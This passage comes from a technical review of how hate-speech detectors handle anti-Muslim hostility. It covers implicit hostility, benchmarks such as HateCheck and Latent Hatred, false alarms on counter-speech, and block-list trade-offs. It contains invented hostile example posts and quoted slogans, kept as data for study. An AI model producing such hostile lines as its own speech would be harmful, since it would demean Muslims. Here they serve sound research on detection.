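| Hostile, with a listed word | 600 | Recall | 90% | ±2.4 |
| Hostile, no listed word | 400 | Recall | 50% | ±4.9 |
| Harmless, with a listed word | 500 | False-alarm rate | 30% | ±4.0 |
| Harmless, no listed word | 500 | False-alarm rate | 5% | ±1.9 |

The second group matters most and is the hardest to fill. The number of posts it needs depends on the margin of error that the builders will accept:

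posts needed = 1.96² × recall × (1 − recall) ÷ margin²

At a recall of 50%, the worst case, a margin of 5 points requires 384 posts and a margin of 10 points requires 96. Fewer than about 100 posts would leave the result too imprecise to be useful. With 400 posts, the margin on the difference between the two recall figures in the table would be about 5.5 points. Posts with coded slurs need their own tag, because they will fall into this group if the list lacks the slur.

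These figures assume that all 2,000 posts are used for testing. An ordinary 10% test set would contain only about 40 posts from the second group, and the margin would be over 15 points. Five-fold cross-validation avoids this by testing on every post. The researchers divide the posts into five parts, train five detectors on four parts each, and test each detector on the part it has not seen. Posts by the same author and near-duplicates must stay in the same part. The true margins will be slightly wider than the formula gives because the five detectors share most of their training data.

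Finding 400 such posts would be expensive. About 1.8% of the tweets in Rahman and colleagues' dataset were hateful and contained no listed word, even after models had picked out the likely candidates. At that rate, annotators would have to label around 22,000 tweets, for roughly $11,500, and many of the hateful tweets they found would be about groups other than Muslims. Searching for everyday words such as "headscarf" and "mosque", or reading replies to news about Muslims, should be cheaper, though each method would bias the sample in its own way.

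The builders should also edit about 200 of the posts to make minimal pairs. Half the edits should change the meaning, and half should change only the trigger word. With that many pairs, the builders can estimate the share the detector classifies correctly to within 7 percentage points overall and 10 for each kind of edit. They should keep the edited versions out of the four groups and the training data.

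A single F1 for the whole dataset would mean little, because the builders chose the size of each group. The figures worth publishing are:

- the word list, the labelling guide, and the size of each group with the annotators' agreement on it (Rahman and colleagues' annotators had a kappa of only 0.16, so part of any gap may come from unreliable labels)
- recall or the false-alarm rate for each group, with margins of error, beside the results of the word list and a bag-of-words model on the same posts
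- the share of decisions that change when the listed words are gone, and the share that change when the same number of random words are gone
- the share of minimal pairs with both posts correct, separately for each kind of edit
- the share of posts flagged in a stream collected without keywords, and the precision on 200 of those flags

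## Hostility that contains no trigger word

Hostile posts without a listed word are hard to collect, and hard to describe because they share no common vocabulary. The invented examples below show five forms of anti-Muslim hostility that a word list would miss.

| Form | Example | What the reader has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotype | "Honest bloke for a Muslim. He even brought my wallet back." | The implied claim that most Muslims are dishonest |
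| Insinuation | "The mosque is extending again. Nobody ever asks where the money comes from." | The accusation itself, which the writer leaves out |
| Demographic threat | "Two Mohammeds in my class photo, eleven in my son's. Do the maths." | The belief that Muslims are taking over |
| Irony | "Another mosque. Just what the high street needed." | The writer's real opinion |
| Stress on a culprit's religion | "Muslim driver fined for parking in a bus lane." | The fact that religion has nothing to do with parking |

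A reader can work out the stereotype from the sentence alone, because of what "for a" implies. To fully understand the demographic threat, the reader must know the conspiracy theory that Muslims are replacing the native population. The line about the high street could be a sincere welcome, so the reader needs to know something about the writer to judge whether it is hostile. To understand a coded slur, like those on which Mustafa and colleagues tested GPT-4, the reader only needs to know what one word means.

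Posts that stress a culprit's religion are the hardest of these to judge. One headline about a Muslim driver is weak evidence of hostility, but an account that posts a hundred of them and never mentions a Christian driver is plainly hostile. A detector that receives one post at a time cannot detect that pattern, however well it is trained.

All five examples mention Muslims, a mosque or a Muslim name. A detector that flags any mention of Muslims, as one of Balkır and colleagues' detectors did, would catch most of them without recognising the hostility. High recall on implicit posts is therefore impressive only if the detector does not also flag harmless posts on the same subjects.

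People disagree about implicit hostility too. For *ParsHate*, Bokaei, Magdy and Webber (2026) had three native speakers label 10,000 Persian tweets for hate of all kinds. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators, was 0.69 for whether a tweet was hateful but 0.51 for whether the hate was implicit. References to culture or history were the most common implicit form and had the lowest agreement (0.43), mainly because some annotators recognized allusions that others missed.

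In *Leveraging World Knowledge in Implicit Hate Speech Detection*, Lin (2022) tried to give a model some of the missing knowledge. A program picked out the people, places and groups in each tweet and added a short description of each from Wikipedia. For example, in a tweet promoting an interview with Robert Spencer, the description identified him as an American blogger and opponent of Islam.

Over 90% of the hateful tweets in Lin's data were implicit. The descriptions raised macro-F1 from 0.65 to 0.75 for separating hateful tweets from harmless ones. But they lowered it from 0.52 to 0.41 for sorting implicit tweets by form, and F1 for irony fell from 0.33 to 0.20. A description of who Spencer is doesn't show whether a writer is joking. The descriptions may also have acted as new trigger words. Lin found that the model gave a high weight to "rally" in the description of Charlottesville, the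 site of a white supremacist rally in 2017. A news report about the city would come with the same description.

### Weak and strong hostility in British tweets

The 2018 detector by Vidgen and Yasseri graded hostility to Muslims by strength. They defined strong hostility as explicit negativity towards all Muslims, such as calling them barbarians. Weak hostility was either milder negativity towards all Muslims, such as a remark about their unusual customs, or explicit negativity towards some of them. Weakly hostile posts can contain trigger words, so the detector's results are only indirect evidence about implicit hostility.

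The tweets came from followers of six British political parties, from 45 far-right accounts, and from people who mentioned those accounts. Out of 140 million tweets, three annotators labelled 4,000, including 1,000 from searches for "Muslims" and "Islam". They judged 3,106 not hostile, 484 weakly hostile and 410 strongly hostile. To balance the classes, Vidgen and Yasseri discarded 86% of the non-hostile tweets at random. They kept 447, the average size of the two hostile classes, which left 1,341 tweets in total.

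The main input was GloVe, which gives each word a fixed vector based on the words that tend to occur near it, so "terrorist" has the same vector in every tweet, unlike in BERT. With a simple classifier, vectors trained on 140 million tweets gave an accuracy of 69%, compared with 63% for ready-made vectors. A support vector machine raised this to 72%, and six extra features, including the number of mosques mentioned and whether the tweet was a retweet, brought it to 75%.

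A version that recorded only which words occurred in a tweet was 30% accurate. Labelling every tweet "weak" would have been 36% accurate, so the classifier was probably a poor fit for that input. The result is therefore not evidence that single words carry little information.

The number of mosques mentioned was consistently a useful feature, although people mention mosques in friendly tweets as well as hostile ones. This suggests the detector was partly separating tweets about Muslims from tweets about other things. Three quarters of the labelled tweets didn't come from the search for "Muslims" and "Islam", so many of the harmless ones probably had nothing to do with either.

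With the three grades kept separate, the 300 far-right tweets in the final test divide as follows.

| | Detector: none | Detector: weak | Detector: strong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators: none | 91 | 22 | 4 | 117 |
| Annotators: weak | 8 | 68 | 23 | 99 |
| Annotators: strong | 1 | 10 | 73 | 84 |

The detector graded 232 of the 300 tweets correctly, or 77%. Of its 68 errors, 63 were off by one grade. It graded eight weakly hostile tweets as harmless, but only one strongly hostile tweet.

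The detector graded 57,630 tweets in the full collection as harmless, 36,963 as weak and 14,895 as strong. Scaling the counts to those totals suggests that it graded about 14% of the weakly hostile tweets and about 4% of the strongly hostile ones as harmless. Both estimates are rough because they depend on the nine hostile tweets in the first column.

The annotators also found weak hostility harder to label, with a kappa of 0.74 on the training tweets, compared with 0.91 for strong hostility. Many of the tweets classed as harmless in the final test also expressed hatred of other groups, such as immigrants, in similar language. These results may not apply to current models, because the detector was built on fixed word vectors and had little means of using context.

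### The Latent Hatred benchmark

ElSherief, Ziems and colleagues (2021), in *Latent Hatred*, built a large test in which slurs would be of little help in detecting hate. They started with 4.7 million tweets from the most followed accounts of eight kinds of American hate group, including anti-Muslim groups, and kept those with words typical of each ideology. They then removed tweets that an existing classifier labelled offensive and any that contained a word from two lists of slurs and swear words. Crowd workers labelled 4,909 of the remaining tweets as implicit hate, 933 as explicit hate and 13,291 as harmless.

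Experts sorted the implicit tweets into six forms. Three of the forms were rare, so the team then added more examples. The last column shows how often their best BERT detector classified a hateful tweet of each form as harmless.

| Form | Tweets at first | Tweets after additions | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incitement, such as praise for hate groups | 1,176 | 1,269 | 36% |
| White grievance | 1,455 | 1,538 | 30% |
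| Stereotypes and misinformation | 1,032 | 1,133 | 23% |
| Inferiority | 241 | 863 | 12% |
| Irony | 134 | 797 | 9% |
| Threats and intimidation | 57 | 666 | 6% |

The 9% miss rate for irony is probably much too low for ordinary ironic tweets. The three forms with the lowest miss rates are the ones for which ElSherief and colleagues added extra examples. They found some of these with an earlier BERT model and took others from two existing collections. They acknowledge that tweets chosen by BERT may be easier for BERT to classify, and that the imported posts contain patterns a model could exploit.

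Overall, the detector had a recall of 0.73 and an F1 of 0.70. A support vector machine that counted words and short phrases reached 0.64. Ordinary vocabulary evidently still predicted the labels fairly well after the team removed the slurs. This fits what Wiegand and colleagues found in datasets built around topics, where words like "football" became signs of abuse.

ElSherief and colleagues examined 100 hateful tweets that BERT had missed. A quarter depended on how the tweet framed a person or group, as in a headline about "three Muslims convicted". 19% relied on an unstated link between two remarks, 17% on idiom, 15% on coded symbols and 15% on irony.

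The "implicit" class is broader than its name suggests. One of the published examples of an implicit stereotype begins "muslims are always wanting to kill someone!" It contains no slur, but it states the stereotype outright, and a keyword list that included "kill" would catch it. Some of the 73% that BERT caught must be posts like this.

### Perspective and polite hostility

Google's Perspective had an F1 of 0.55 on Latent Hatred, little better than flagging every tweet, which would have scored about 0.5 because about a third of the tweets were hateful. Yet Tonneau and colleagues later found that Perspective was usually the best public detector on random tweets.

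González Baquero, Jimenez Amores and Arcila (2025), in *Categorising Anti-Muslim Discourse on Twitter*, reached a similar conclusion for Spain. They studied 21,326 tweets about Islam and Spanish-speaking Muslims from 2010 to 2022 and identified about 6,000 (28.2%) as Islamophobic. They found "explicit and irrational hatred" in 2,475 tweets. If all of these were among the 6,000, about 59% of the Islamophobic tweets expressed hostility in some other way. Many tweets described Muslims as invaders, terrorists or criminals.

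The team concluded that Perspective had "limited effectiveness" on these tweets and that the task needs a specialized tool. Their conference abstract gives no precision or recall, so the size of the problem is unknown. The cause is also unclear, because a tool that rates rudeness may miss a politely worded description of immigration as an invasion whether or not it relies on particular words. Better tests may take a long time to develop in many languages. *When Does Hate Transfer?* (2026), a study of detectors across languages, notes that only some of the languages it covers have labels for implicit hate.

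### Abuse without slurs or swear words

In *Hidden behind the obvious*, Yin and Zubiaga (2022) measured how much abuse in three Twitter datasets contains no obvious trigger words. They used a list of 1,532 slurs and 298 swear words and divided the posts into abusive, merely offensive and normal. The data cover abuse in general, and hostility to Muslims is only a small part of that.

| Dataset | Abusive posts without a listed word | Normal posts with a listed word | BERT's macro-F1 |
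|---|---|---|---|
| AbuseEval | 2,163 of 2,927 (74%) | 583 of 9,460 (6%) | 0.63 |
| Davidson | 22 of 1,430 (2%) | 3,992 of 4,163 (96%) | 0.75 |
| Founta | 2,292 of 4,965 (46%) | 5,517 of 67,881 (8%) | 0.74 |

Mozafari and colleagues reported a weighted F1 of 92% on the Davidson dataset. A random tenth of that dataset would contain about two abusive tweets without a listed word, so a detector could miss both and its score would hardly change.

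In all three datasets, BERT tended to classify abusive posts without listed words as normal, and it made this mistake more readily than it flagged normal posts that contained listed words. BERT also scored lowest on AbuseEval, which has the largest share of abuse without listed words, but this is weaker evidence because the datasets also differ in size and labelling.

Yin and Zubiaga distinguish how often listed words appear in a dataset from how well those words predict the label. Most posts in Davidson contain listed words, but the words predict the label poorly because nearly all the normal posts contain them too. BERT trained on Davidson was better than the other two models at classifying normal posts with swear words as normal, but it still failed on implicit abuse because it had seen so few examples of it.

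They point out that their split between explicit and implicit posts depends on slurs and swearing, so a violent post with "hate" or "kill" can count as implicit. The split therefore only loosely tests the criticism that the Reddit detector relies on "terrorist" and "hate".

### Moving between explicit and implicit data

If detectors depend on overt words, a model trained on explicit hate should do worse on implicit hate than on other explicit hate. In *HatePrototypes*, Proskurina, Carpentier and Velcin (2025) trained BERT separately on four datasets and tested each model on all four. They treat HateXplain and OLID as explicit, and Latent Hatred and SBIC (posts that imply stereotypes) as implicit. The table gives the macro-F1 of the ordinary BERT detectors, calculated from the gains they reported for their own method.

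| Trained on | HateXplain | OLID | Latent Hatred | SBIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain (explicit) | 0.78 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.43 |
| OLID (explicit) | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Latent Hatred (implicit) | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| SBIC (implicit) | 0.51 | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.82 |

The detectors trained on explicit data were predicted to do worse on the implicit datasets, but they averaged 0.56 on those and 0.52 on the other explicit dataset. On each dataset, detectors trained on other datasets scored 10 to 39 points lower than the detector trained on that dataset. A low score on an implicit dataset may therefore be due to differences in topic, labelling or prevalence.

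Datasets also don't divide cleanly into explicit and implicit. ElSherief and colleagues found swear words in 28.5% of SBIC's hateful posts. Researchers have designed training methods for implicit hate, but *Aligning Implied Statements for Implicit Hate Speech Generalizability* (2026) still describes transfer between datasets as difficult.

Splitting a single dataset by style would remove many of these differences. Zhao, Patwa and colleagues (2025) split four datasets this way in *Causality Guided Representation Learning for Cross-Style Hate Speech Detection*. BERT trained on explicit hate caught 87% to 100% of the implicit posts. Taken at face value, this result would refute the idea that such detectors miss implicit hate.

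BERT seems to have flagged almost everything. On AbuseEval its recall was 1.00 and its precision was 0.14, which is about the share of implicit hate in that dataset once the explicit hate is removed. The cause is more likely a fault in the set-up, such as a training set with hardly any harmless posts, than the reliance on surface cues such as slurs that Zhao and colleagues blame. A detector that relied on slurs would not have flagged posts without them.

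Another sign of trouble in their results is that ShieldGemma, a ready-made moderation model that they didn't train, has the same precision, recall and F1 on implicit and explicit posts in three of the four datasets. This would be very unlikely if the test posts were different. The reverse experiment, in which BERT trained on implicit hate caught only 44% and 49% of the explicit posts in two datasets, deserves little weight for the same reason.

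A smaller experiment by the same team is more promising. They had GPT-4 rewrite 1,000 explicitly hateful tweets without the slurs and open insults, and kept 375 after people checked that the meaning was the same. On the rewritten tweets, HateBERT and HateXplain, two older detectors trained on explicit hate, had macro-F1 scores of 0.56 and 0.55, while the team's own method scored 0.76. The team did not compare these scores with scores on the original tweets, so how much the rewriting affected detection is unknown.

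Large language models still have this problem. *Sledgehammer or Scalpel?* (2026) reports that they do well without special training but struggle with sarcasm and context. In *Improving Implicit Hate Speech Detection via a Community-Driven Multi-Agent Framework*, Gajewska, Budzynska and Chudziak (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model, on posts about six groups, including Muslims. With standard prompts, it caught only 42–59% of the hateful posts.

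### The detector that caught 143 of 144

The best result on implicit hostility to Muslims is still from *Beyond Binary*, in which Aldreabi and colleagues correctly classified 143 of 144 "implicit or mild" posts. However, that class includes overt posts, test data may have leaked into training, and the way the team combined two platforms is also a problem.

They used 2,408 posts each from Reddit and Twitter.

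| | Reddit | Twitter |
|---|---|---|
| Not Islamophobic | 1,614 (67%) | 524 (22%) |
| Implicit or mild | 388 (16%) | 1,062 (44%) |
| Explicit or severe | 406 (17%) | 822 (34%) |
| Average length in characters | 281 | 98 |

Without using any words about Muslims, a rule that called every tweet Islamophobic and every Reddit comment harmless would be right 73% of the time, compared with 56% for calling everything Islamophobic. A network could easily tell the platforms apart by length, hashtags or the way people address one another. Recognizing tweets would especially help with the "implicit or mild" class, since 73% of its posts are tweets.

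The platform can't explain the whole result. Each site has fairly similar numbers of mild and severe hostile posts, yet the detector confused the two classes only once in the test. Vocabulary is a likely reason. The team defined the severe class partly by derogatory and threatening language, and its published examples contain swearing and "Kill Muslims", so a detector could learn to separate severe posts from milder ones largely by their words.

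The version with six subclasses is more informative because it separates stereotypes from "negative assumptions". One negative assumption, that Muslims "don't believe in modern science", contains no trigger word. The detector put 29 of the 41 negative assumptions in the test set (71%) in the right subclass, compared with 98 of the 103 stereotypes (95%).

Eight of the 12 errors would do little harm in practice, because the detector still gave the posts a hostile label (stereotype for six, incitement for two). It labelled the other four as harmless religious debate. It therefore identified 37 of the 41 posts as hostile, or 90%, with a margin of error of about 9 points. If the test was sound, this is much better than we would expect from the critics' argument.

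The composition of the test set raises doubts about that. The full dataset contains 864 posts labelled hate speech and 364 labelled incitement or discrimination, so a random tenth should have about 86 and 36. The published test set has 51 and 76. Swapping the two labels would bring the numbers closer, but the test set would still have more incitement or discrimination posts than expected. Either the published matrix contains a mistake or the team didn't split the data at random.

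Aldreabi and colleagues published no separate scores for Reddit and Twitter. Training the detector on one platform and testing it on the other would show how much its score had gained from recognizing which platform a post came from, though some of the drop in score would come from differences in how people write on the two platforms.

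## False alarms on harmless posts that use the same words

A detector that relies on trigger words also flags harmless posts that contain them. These invented examples show four kinds of post at risk:

- **News:** "Terrorist jailed for life over mosque bombing."
- **Quoted abuse:** "Someone sprayed 'Muslims are vermin' on the bus shelter. Disgusting."
- **A denied stereotype:** "Muslims don't hate this country."
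- **Personal experience:** "A man on the train called me a terrorist because of my headscarf."

In each post, a few other words ("jailed", "sprayed", "don't", "called me") show that the writer isn't attacking Muslims, but a detector that relies on keywords gives these words little weight. The writer of the last post is a target of anti-Muslim hate speech, and a false alarm could get her post about it removed.

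### How "Muslim" becomes a trigger word

Hateful posts about Muslims usually name them. If the harmless posts in a dataset are mostly about other subjects, the word "Muslim" separates the two classes well, and a detector can learn to flag any mention of Muslims.

Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, studied a neural detector of toxic comments that gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". They had trained it on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. "Gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. For "muslim" the figures were 0.2% and 0.1%.

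About 10% of the comments were toxic. By a rough calculation from that figure, more than half of the comments containing "gay" were toxic, compared with about a fifth (perhaps 25 out of 128) of those containing "muslim". "Muslim" was a much weaker sign of toxicity in this dataset than "gay", though comments containing it were still about twice as likely to be toxic as the average comment.

To measure the bias, Dixon and colleagues put a wide range of group names into the same sentence templates, such as "I am a [group] person, ask me anything" and "I hate all [group]". This gave them 77,000 test sentences, half of them toxic. They calculated the false-alarm rate for each name and added up its distances from the overall rate:

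false positive equality difference = sum over all names of |overall false-alarm rate − false-alarm rate for that name|

They then added 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles to the training data, choosing ones that contained the most affected names. Because toxic comments tend to be short, they also balanced the additions by length. The measure fell from 74.13 to 52.94. Adding the same number of random passages instead raised it slightly, to 77.72, so the improvement came from the names, not the extra text. The detector's ability to rank ordinary comments by toxicity hardly changed.

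These figures are too large for a single detector, because each distance is at most 1 and the list had 51 names, so the sum can't exceed 51. Dixon and colleagues trained each version ten times, and the published figures are probably totals over the ten runs. If so, the false-alarm rate for a typical name differed from the overall rate by about 15 percentage points before the change and 10 points after it.

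The measure would also give a perfect score of zero to a detector that flagged every harmless sentence, because the detector's false-alarm rate would be the same for every name. Adding harmless mentions of "Muslim" to the training data does not reduce reliance on "terrorist" unless the new passages contain that word too. Another approach is to penalise a model during training for giving weight to group names.

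### HateCheck

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) built *HateCheck*, a broader test that covers denials and quotations as well as group names. They reviewed earlier research and interviewed 21 people who worked on online hate at 16 British, German and American organisations, some of which represent Muslims. Several interviewees complained that moderation systems punish people who quote abuse to call it out.

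This work produced 59 candidate abilities to test. Röttger and colleagues kept 29, dropping those that needed context beyond a single post and those on which people disagree about the right answer, such as recognising hateful humour. Eighteen of the tests contain hateful posts. The other 11 contain harmless posts that differ as little as possible from hateful ones, such as "I love immigrants", which is paired with "I hate immigrants".

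The researchers wrote 3,901 short posts, mostly by putting the names of seven groups into 460 templates. Five annotators labelled each post, and their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.93. For 22 posts, fewer than four of the five agreed with the intended label. The researchers removed these and every other post from the same templates, which left 2,563 hateful posts and 1,165 harmless ones.

They tested two BERT detectors, one trained on the Davidson tweets and one on the Founta tweets, and two commercial tools, Google's Perspective and Two Hat's SiftNinja. The table shows the share of posts each one flagged. A perfect detector would flag none of the posts in the first six rows and all of those in the last.

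| Posts | Number | BERT (Davidson) | BERT (Founta) | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral, "I live with two Muslims" | 126 | 79% | 41% | 16% | 0% |
| Positive, "Muslims are great" | 189 | 78% | 47% | 46% | 0% |
| Negated hate, "No Muslim deserves to die" | 133 | 87% | 88% | 96% | 4% |
| Counter-speech that quotes hate | 173 | 73% | 67% | 84% | 20% |
| Counter-speech that refers to hate | 141 | 71% | 70% | 82% | 21% |
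| All harmless posts | 1,165 | 64% | 52% | 52% | 13% |
| All hateful posts | 2,563 | 76% | 66% | 90% | 9% |

Counter-speech here means a direct reply that opposes hate, such as "You have to stop calling Muslims disgusting." SiftNinja appears to do well on harmless posts only because it flagged so few posts overall, and it flagged counter-speech more than twice as often as hate. The two BERT detectors classified 63% and 60% of posts correctly, less than the 69% that a rule flagging every post would get right.

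The Davidson detector apparently treated group names themselves as evidence of hate. Perspective's errors are harder to explain by single words. It flagged only 16% of neutral mentions and 2% of harmless posts that contained swearing but no group name, yet it flagged nearly every denial of hate. It probably responded to a group name combined with a harsh word such as "die" and gave little weight to "no" or "not".

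On posts that named Muslims, the two BERT detectors were right 72% and 74% of the time, and Perspective was right 80% of the time. The detectors were about as accurate on these posts as on posts naming most other groups, and much more accurate than on posts naming women, where the Davidson detector was right only 35% of the time. But these figures combine hateful and harmless posts. Judging by the sizes of the tests, at most about 26% of the posts naming Muslims were harmless, so a rule that flagged every post naming Muslims would have been right at least about 74% of the time. The BERT detectors' scores are therefore weak evidence of whether they could tell a harmless mention of Muslims from an attack.

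Röttger and colleagues warn that a good result on HateCheck shows only that a detector lacks a particular weakness. A bad result doesn't show what caused it. But the two BERT detectors have the same design and still differed by 38 points on neutral mentions, so the training data must matter a great deal.

### Later versions and newer detectors

*Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extended the HateCheck tests to ten languages, including Arabic and Mandarin. It left out reclaimed slurs, which most of the languages lack. *SGHateCheck* (2024) extended the tests to languages spoken in Singapore. *GPT-HateCheck* (2024) used a language model to write the posts, which made them more varied than those built from templates like "We are a group of [group]", though some didn't test what they were supposed to.

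*SEAHateCheck* (Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues, 2026), the most recent extension, covers Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese and includes Muslims among its targets. Language models helped translate the templates. Three native speakers checked each post, and the team kept the 13,579 on which all three agreed. The models tested still struggled with counter-speech, and slang was the hardest category.

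In English, the newest models make few mistakes on the original test. Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2026), in *To Jev or Not?*, gave several models HateCheck's definition of hate speech, and GPT-6 Sol reached a macro-F1 of 0.976, which corresponds to about 76 mistakes. Even if all of them were false alarms, the model would have flagged under 7% of the harmless posts, whereas Perspective flagged over half in 2020. However, the posts have been public for years, so newer models may have seen them in training.

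Small models did much worse, and one with 2 billion parameters scored 0.48. GPT-6 Sol scored only 0.68 on real comments from YouTube, Reddit and Twitter. Disagreement over what counts as hate probably explains part of that difference, but posts with one clear answer are also easier to classify.

### An audit of commercial tools

Platforms often buy moderation tools from large companies. For *Lost in Moderation* (2025), Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues tested five such tools in 2024, from Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Jigsaw, which develops Perspective. The tools wrongly flagged 41% to 77% of the non-hateful posts in HateXplain and 1% to 39% of the non-hateful statements in ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written statements about minorities.

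Hartmann and colleagues used SHAP to find the words that contributed most to the false alarms. For Perspective on ToxiGen, the top word was "terrorist", and "muslim" was among the top five for OpenAI's tool. This is the most direct evidence that "terrorist" causes false alarms, but Perspective had only about 50 false alarms on ToxiGen. The researchers also didn't run the same analysis on correct decisions, where "terrorist" may have been just as prominent.

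A second experiment replaced the names of minorities with those of majority groups and kept the rest of each sentence the same. Amazon's tool gave harmless sentences noticeably higher hate scores when they named Muslims or Jews. OpenAI's was the least biased overall. Google's showed no large bias against names for Muslims, although it had often flagged harmless posts about them. Hartmann and colleagues suggest that it may have been reacting to related words such as "Islam".

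The coders also read 928 false alarms and sorted them by cause. Depending on the tool, 9–35% were descriptive statements, 6–27% were neutral sentences in which a group name seemed to trigger the flag, and 6–9% were counter-speech. The coders saw the SHAP weights while sorting, so these categories aren't independent evidence that the words caused the false alarms. They judged 2–13% of the supposed false alarms to be hateful.

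### Quoting hate to oppose it

Linguists distinguish using a phrase such as "Muslims are vermin" from mentioning it, for example to report seeing it on a bus shelter. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) tested detectors on expert-written replies to hateful statements. Perspective's toxicity score flagged 20% of the replies as hateful, GPT-3.5 11% and GPT-4 9%.

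The false-alarm rates for replies about Muslims were 7% for GPT-3.5 and 5% for GPT-4. The rates for replies about Jews were higher, at 14% and 12%. GPT-4 was also tested on whether it could tell if a reply used hateful language or only mentioned it. It often recognized a reply as harmless even when it failed this test, but it made over three times as many false alarms on the replies it got wrong in the test as on those it got right. The results involving this test also include replies to misinformation.

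Gligorić and colleagues found that GPT-4 flagged 29% of replies to hate when the replies contained quotation marks and 7% when they did not, even though quotation marks show that the words belong to someone else. But the percentages imply that only seven replies had quotation marks and that GPT-4 flagged two of them. Replies to misinformation showed the same pattern, also in a small sample. This may be because exact quotations contain harsher language than paraphrases.

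Explaining the distinction to GPT-4, with examples and an instruction to reason step by step, cut its false alarm rate from 8.9% to 1.6%. The share of hateful statements it caught fell only from 80% to 78%. Gligorić and colleagues acknowledge that this approach could help people avoid detection by disguising their own views as quotations.

### Who bears the errors

Muslims who write about anti-Muslim abuse, people who defend them, journalists who cover attacks, and ex-Muslims and atheists who criticise Islam all use many of the same words as hateful posts. None of the tests above measures how often detectors flag posts written by Muslims, because the datasets record whom a post mentions but not who wrote it.

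Related evidence exists for other groups. On a neighbourhood-based social network, five widely used moderation algorithms disproportionately flagged posts in which people described experiencing racism. Human users did too, so trigger words can't be the whole explanation. *Confronting Abusive Language Online* (2020), a survey of the field, relays complaints from Black activists that Facebook deleted their posts about racism, and from activists and journalists in the Middle East that its algorithms misclassified their posts as terrorist propaganda.

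A clearer example is the rule about "shaheed" at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. The Arabic word is often translated as "martyr", but people also use it for victims of accidents, and it is a given name in some Muslim communities. Meta removed every post that applied the word to a person on its list of dangerous individuals, including news reports and condemnations. The company believed the word probably led to more removals than any other word or phrase.

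The Oversight Board, which Meta funds but which operates independently, concluded in March 2024 that Meta's ban on the word "shaheed" was disproportionate and fell hardest on speakers of Arabic and other languages that have borrowed the word, many of them Muslim. Jewish Insider's *Meta to end ban of word 'shaheed' after year-long review* (2024) reported in July that Meta would drop the ban. The ban was a written rule about terrorism, not something a hate speech detector had learned, but it shows how a large platform can burden many Muslim users by treating one word as proof of a violation.

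The harm also depends on what a platform does with flagged posts. Dixon and colleagues point out that automatic removal makes it harder to discuss the groups whose names trigger a detector. If moderators instead review every comment before publication and start with the highest-scoring ones, harmless comments naming those groups could appear sooner than others.

### Why a longer block list raises recall and false alarms together

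A platform that keeps missing hateful posts may add words to a block list, which flags any post containing a listed word regardless of the detector's output. Posts that the detector already flags stay flagged, so adding words can raise recall and the number of false alarms but cannot lower either.

In the invented stream of 10,000 posts about an attack, "terrorist" appeared in 80 hateful posts and 1,425 harmless ones. Blocking the word would catch at most 80 more hateful posts and could cause as many as 1,425 more false alarms. A coded slur is a better candidate for the blocklist because it seldom appears in harmless posts, although the rule will still block people who quote the slur to condemn it.

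Adding a word raises F1 only if

share of newly flagged posts that are hateful > current F1 ÷ 2

For a detector with an F1 of 0.90, adding a word to the block list raises the score only if more than 45% of the newly flagged posts are hateful. This is easy on a test set where half the posts are hateful, but much harder in ordinary traffic. A team that chooses its block list by test score will therefore tend to add too many words.

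Checking each match in context can limit these false alarms. *Explain the Flag* (Liartis, Kaldeli and colleagues, 2026) combined language models with a vocabulary of 3,904 derogatory English terms. When a text contained a listed term, the model used a description of the term's meanings to classify that use as offensive or not. A small model based on Llama improved little because its recall rose from 0.78 to 0.82 while its precision fell from 0.87 to 0.82. With Claude Sonnet 3.7, a larger model from 2025, recall rose from 0.76 to 0.89 and precision fell only from 0.93 to 0.92.

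## Training methods meant to reduce reliance on words

Checking each match with a second model can correct a detector's output but doesn't change the detector. Other researchers change the training in the hope that the detector will learn to use context. They penalise the use of certain words, edit the training posts, reshape the vectors that represent posts, or send different posts to different models. Most of the gains are modest, and many were measured only on held-out posts from the dataset used for training. Few of these studies report separate scores for hostility to Muslims.

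### Penalising the importance of group names

Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, trained a simple word-counting model on posts from Gab, a social network popular with the far right. From its most heavily weighted words they picked 25 identity terms, including "muslim", "black" and "homosexual". They then trained BERT to minimise

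loss = classification loss + α × sum of φ(word)² over the listed words in the post

where φ is the importance of a word and α sets the strength of the penalty. To calculate φ, they masked the word and measured how far the log-odds of hate fell, averaging over versions of the post in which a language model had replaced the neighbouring words. The result reflects what the word contributes by itself, so BERT can still learn that "Muslims" matters in combination with "vermin".

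The one-word model from earlier, which gave "terrorist" a weight of 2.77, illustrates the penalty's effect. In that model, φ is the weight. With α at 0.1, the best weight for the same 1,000 invented posts drops to 1.06, and the predicted probability of hate for a post containing the word falls from 91% to 70%. With α at 1, the weight is 0.19 and the probability is 54%. Because this model has no other information, the penalty only makes it less certain, whereas BERT can also use the rest of the post.

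Kennedy and colleagues trained one set of detectors on Gab posts and another on sentences from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum. They measured false alarms on New York Times articles that contained the listed words, assuming the articles were harmless apart from quotations.

| Training | Gab F1 | Gab recall | News flagged | Stormfront F1 | News flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 0.68 | 0.67 | 22% | 0.55 | 8% |
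| Listed words deleted | 0.63 | 0.60 | 10% | 0.55 | 8% |
| Penalty, α = 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 17% | 0.56 | 6% |
| Penalty, α = 1 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 10% | 0.55 | 5% |

For the Gab detectors, the stronger penalty reduced false alarms as much as deleting the words did, without the loss of recall that deletion caused. A cruder version of φ, which left the neighbouring words in place, also cut false alarms to 11%, but F1 fell to 0.64. This supports penalising a word's separate effect but not its effect in combination with other words.

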